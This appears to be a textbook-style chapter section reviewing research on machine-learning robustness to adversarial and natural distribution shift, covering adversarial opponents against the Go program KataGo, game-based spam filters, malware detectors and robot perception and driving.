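Most of the tests so far fix the attacker's method and budget in advance, or use a fixed set of shifted images. Deployed systems face less controlled changes. A Go program plays opponents who look for its weaknesses, a robot encounters new lighting and new rooms, and spam filters and malware detectors face accidental and malicious changes at the same time.

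### Go programs and retrained opponents

Go is a board game in which two players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents solely to beat it. These opponents could run KataGo's network on any position but not see its weights, and they made only legal moves.

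The first opponent tricked KataGo into passing and ending the game too early, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead. After Wang and colleagues added a rule against passing early, this opponent lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a second opponent against the patched program, and it exploited a different weakness by luring KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and capturing the whole ring. This opponent won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is more than KataGo needs to beat the best human players. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

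The second opponent is bad at Go and loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by steering the game into positions that probably came up too rarely in self-play for KataGo to learn them. This makes it a source of malicious distribution shift. A Go expert among the researchers learned the strategy from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a KataGo program on a public server.

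From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions containing the ring trap. This mild form of adversarial training worked against the original opponent, which won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 network that examined 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further against the defended networks. It won 47% of 400 games, even though KataGo now examined 4,096 positions per move. The retrained opponent still used a version of the ring trap.

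Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training an opponent and training KataGo against it for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design. They trained new opponents against each defended program, and every opponent in this table won with some form of the ring trap:

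| Defence | Positions examined per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| More such positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The table shows that none of the defences removed the weakness, but it can't be used to rank them because the amount of search differs. Another opponent found a new weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 network searching 512 positions per move.

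The nine-round defence is the clearest example of how a fixed benchmark can overstate robustness to an adaptive opponent. With enough search, the final network lost only a few per cent of its games against the opponents from earlier rounds, so it would have looked almost completely robust on a test made up of those opponents. But a new opponent, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended network, won 81% of games when the network searched 512 positions per move. It won only 4% when the network searched 4,096, so the defence did make attacks harder. A fixed set of foggy photographs does not have this problem, because fog does not change in response to a defence.

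These failures seem to occur because the networks learned particular ring shapes without learning the general idea. To a person, the rings that beat successive versions of KataGo look much the same and are about equally easy to defend against. A trade-off between accuracy and robustness cannot explain the failures, because a perfect Go player would both win ordinary games and resist every trap.

Whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage depends on whether one counts all of the defending network's training or only the nine rounds. The last opponent took 26% as much computation to train as the network it attacked had taken in total. Within the nine rounds, however, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program, if somebody finds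 a way to generate them with less computation.

KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals had used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. Years of use without a reported failure are therefore weak evidence that a system would withstand a deliberate search for weaknesses.

### Spam filters tested on later mail

An archive of old email contains both malicious and accidental shift, because spammers reword messages to get past filters and also start selling different things. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) models the change as a game between a filter and email senders, in which both sides choose once, at the same time. In the earlier model by Dalvi and colleagues, the two sides responded to each other in turn.

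Each message is a list of numbers $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, which is $+1$ for spam and $-1$ for legitimate mail. The filter chooses weights $w$, and the sender changes each message to $x_i'$. With equal weight on every message, the filter minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n L(w\cdot x_i', y_i) + \frac{\rho_f}{2}\|w\|_2^2,$$

while the sender minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n L(w\cdot x_i', -1) + \frac{\rho_s}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i' - x_i\|_2^2.$$

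The sender wants every message to look legitimate and incurs a penalty for each change, much like the opponent in Sinha and colleagues' method. Unlike a purely worst-case opponent, however, the sender gains nothing from getting legitimate mail blocked.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side can do better by changing only its own. Brückner and colleagues proved that there is exactly one if $\rho_f\rho_s > 1$, a condition that requires a large enough penalty on the sender's changes. Uniqueness matters in practice because, with several equilibria, each side may prepare for a different one, and the result can be arbitrarily bad for either.

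They compared filters on four collections of real email, which covered periods from three months to about seven years. They trained each filter on samples of the oldest mail and tested it on 20 later periods per collection, or 80 in all. The table counts the periods in which each filter was significantly better or worse than a support vector machine with standard training:

| Filter | Better | Worse |
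|---|---|---|
| Game-based support vector machine | 65 | 2 |
| Game-based logistic regression | 57 | 8 |
| Worst-case deletion of words | 20 | 30 |

The last row shows a version of Globerson and Roweis's method, set to guard against the removal of up to 25 words from each spam message. On real mail that arrived later, this form of robust optimisation did slightly worse than standard training. The game-based filters may have done better because their opponent was less extreme, or because it could add words as well as remove them, but the experiment did not test these explanations separately.

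The game-based filters' advantage seems to come from coping with changes in the mail, not from filtering better in general. When training and test messages came from the same period of one collection, ordinary logistic regression scored 0.957 and the game-based version 0.924 on the F-measure, which combines the share of spam caught with the share of flagged messages that are spam. In the three-month collection, where the mail had little time to change, all the methods performed about equally well.

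In the game's solution, the sender altered spam heavily but changed fewer than two words in the average legitimate message. Training therefore prepared the filters mainly for changes in spam, and their success suggests that spam changed in roughly the expected way. The archive does not show why the mail changed, however, so we cannot conclude that spammers made those changes to evade filters.

The test also doesn't measure how spammers would respond to the new filters. The spammers in the archive may have been reacting to the filters of their day, but none had encountered Brückner and colleagues' filters.

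Two further results limit the method's practical value. On the collection from an email provider, its advantage shrank as the training sample grew to 3,200 messages, and training took up to 150 times as long as standard training. Brückner and colleagues also tried to choose the sender's penalty $\rho_s$ using mail from just after the training period. The choice made almost no difference to accuracy on that mail but mattered more on later mail, so the size of the uncertainty set was hard to choose even with recent data from the right source.

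### Malware detectors that age and face evasion

Malware detectors become less accurate as malicious programs change, and researchers explain the decline differently. *TIF* (2025), which proposes a training method for Android detectors, attributes it to "natural distribution changes". McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, argue that the change is at least partly linked to evasion, because malware authors keep adapting to avoid detection. Both explanations can apply to the same program, since its author may have rewritten it to add a function, to hide it, or both.

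Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, measured ageing and evasion on one Windows detector, which converts each program file into an image and classifies it with a neural network. They trained the detector on malware from March to May 2024, updated it monthly with 500 labelled programs from the current month, and tested each update on the following month's malware. In each month, between 27% and 50% of the malware families had not appeared in the month before.

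The first attack used projected gradient descent on the image, which can produce images that match no working program. The second altered the program file itself and kept it working. Against the new detector without any defence, the first attack succeeded every time and the second 13% of the time. The second attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against an older detector, so the new detector's design already gave considerable protection against that attack.

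Adversarial training protected only against the type of attack used in training. Image attacks with a budget of 2/255 succeeded between 2% and 5% of the time against the best models trained on them, but those models had no consistent protection against altered files. Training on altered files reduced that attack's success rate from 13% to 5% or less, but the image attack still succeeded every time.

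Every test used malware from the month after the update, so the detection rates without an attacker show how adversarial training affected detection of new malware. The rates stayed within 8% of the undefended detector's after training with the small image budget, and fell by 10–16% with a budget of 8/255. Training on altered files from the current month changed the rates by at most 4%, but altering the older malware as well lowered them by 32–44%. Li and colleagues suggest that the altered old files resembled neither ordinary old malware nor new malware.

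These results don't suggest that training against evasion slowed the detector's ageing. But the detector was never more than a month out of date, so the experiment provides little evidence about how it would age over several years without updates.

McFadden and colleagues studied Android malware detectors over time. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacking program that could apply what it had learned against one detector to others. Across seven detectors, it evaded detection in 78.8% of attempts on average. Adversarial training with this attack reduced its success rate, and that of an older attack, to below 17%. Training with the older attack left the detector more than five times as vulnerable to the new one. The protection also weakened when the attacker could make kinds of changes that the defender had not used in training.

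Detectors trained this way still lost accuracy as malware changed. McFadden and colleagues recovered that accuracy with active learning, in which people label selected new programs and the detector trains on them. But these updates made the detector easier to evade again. A modified form of active learning, designed to preserve robustness, kept both the accuracy and the resistance to evasion. In this case, one detector could handle both kinds of shift, but it needed fresh labels to keep up with changing malware and adversarial training to resist evasion.

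In both studies, the attackers were programs run by the researchers. Records from detectors in use would include attacks by real criminals, but they would be harder to interpret. A company that strengthens its detector usually sends the update to all its customers, so no similar group is left on the old version for comparison. If infections then fall, the cause could be the update, an arrest, or attackers moving to easier targets.

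Failures are also under-reported. A malware author who gets past a detector has good reason to keep quiet, and the victim may never find out. Public collections contain only programs that somebody has recognised as malware, so detection rates measured on them are probably too high.

### Robots in new rooms, light and seasons

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, tested robust optimisation on a physical robot that follows a person from about a metre away. One network uses camera images to detect gestures that switch the robot on and off. Another receives 541 distance measurements from a laser scanner and chooses one of seven movements. The seven test scenarios for each network involved no attacker and included direct sunlight, artificial light, a person in a surgical mask, and a narrow hallway.

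For the camera network, Lechner and colleagues used ordinary adversarial training with budgets of 1 and 2 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Across the seven scenarios, the network with standard training and the one trained at a budget of 1 each misclassified two gestures, while the one trained at a budget of 2 misclassified 18.

The last figure is weaker evidence against adversarial training than it looks. The network classified only 32.5% of its training images correctly under attack, about what guessing among three classes would give. Lechner and colleagues retrained only the last few layers of a network that had learned from ordinary photographs, which may not have been enough to make it robust. Because adversarial training had failed on this network, the robot's poor performance does not show how it would do if the training had worked.

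For the laser network, the uncertainty set contained situations instead of small perturbations. Training minimised

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^k \max_{x\in D_j} L(\theta, x, z_j),$$

where each $D_j$ is a set of scans with an obstacle less than 20 centimetres away and $z_j$ stands for any movement that is not forwards. Lechner and colleagues used a method that bounds the maximum, so the finished network came with a guarantee that it would not drive forwards in those situations. The mildest version covered obstacles that at least three neighbouring laser beams detected. Stricter versions covered obstacles that only one beam detected.

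The robot completed all seven scenarios with standard training, but only five, four and none with three increasingly strict versions of the guarantee. With so few tests, the drop from seven to five could be luck, but the drop to none could not. Each stricter version failed every scenario that a milder one had failed. The two milder versions failed only while moving forwards, in situations close to those where the guarantee ruled out forward movement. The guarantee was still useful, because an attacker could make the standard network drive the robot forwards when a large object was 10 centimetres ahead.

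Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, asked whether newer methods would change the result, and tested 456 models. For the gesture task, they collected 459 new images that resembled what the robot would see in use. They measured ordinary accuracy on these images and accuracy under attack on separate validation images, at a budget of 8. These are some of the results, in per cent:

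| Network and training | New images | Validation images under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 93.5 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-50, budget 4 | 68.6 | 77.0 |
| Small vision transformer, standard | 94.1 | 0.8 |
| Large vision transformer, standard | 85.9 | 20.8 |
| Large vision transformer, budget 8 and perturbed weights | 88.9 | 89.7 |

Lechner and colleagues conclude that the drawbacks of adversarial training still outweigh its benefits, because the most accurate networks had standard training. But the last two rows show that adversarial training, combined with adversarial changes to the network's weights, made the large transformer strongly resistant to attack without reducing its accuracy on new images. Its accuracy rose by three points, which is within the variation between training runs. It was still about five points less accurate than the best small network, which a developer might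 accept where attacks are likely. The researchers did not test this network on the physical robot.

Adversarial training had no such success in their driving test. Networks learned to steer from recordings made in summer and winter, then drove in a simulator based on real recordings. Each network made 100 runs in each of four conditions: summer, winter, and two absent from training, autumn and night. Most networks with standard training completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road. At the larger adversarial training budgets, no network drove safely even in summer and winter, although larger networks and vision transformers did better than the rest.

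Adversarial training made every type of network drive worse in autumn and at night, with the largest drop in autumn. Standard training gave the best driving in all four conditions. Unlike sets of still images, the simulator also tests the effect of accumulated errors, since a small steering error changes the next camera image and errors can build up until the car leaves the road. The seasons and light came from real recordings, but the tests used no physical car.
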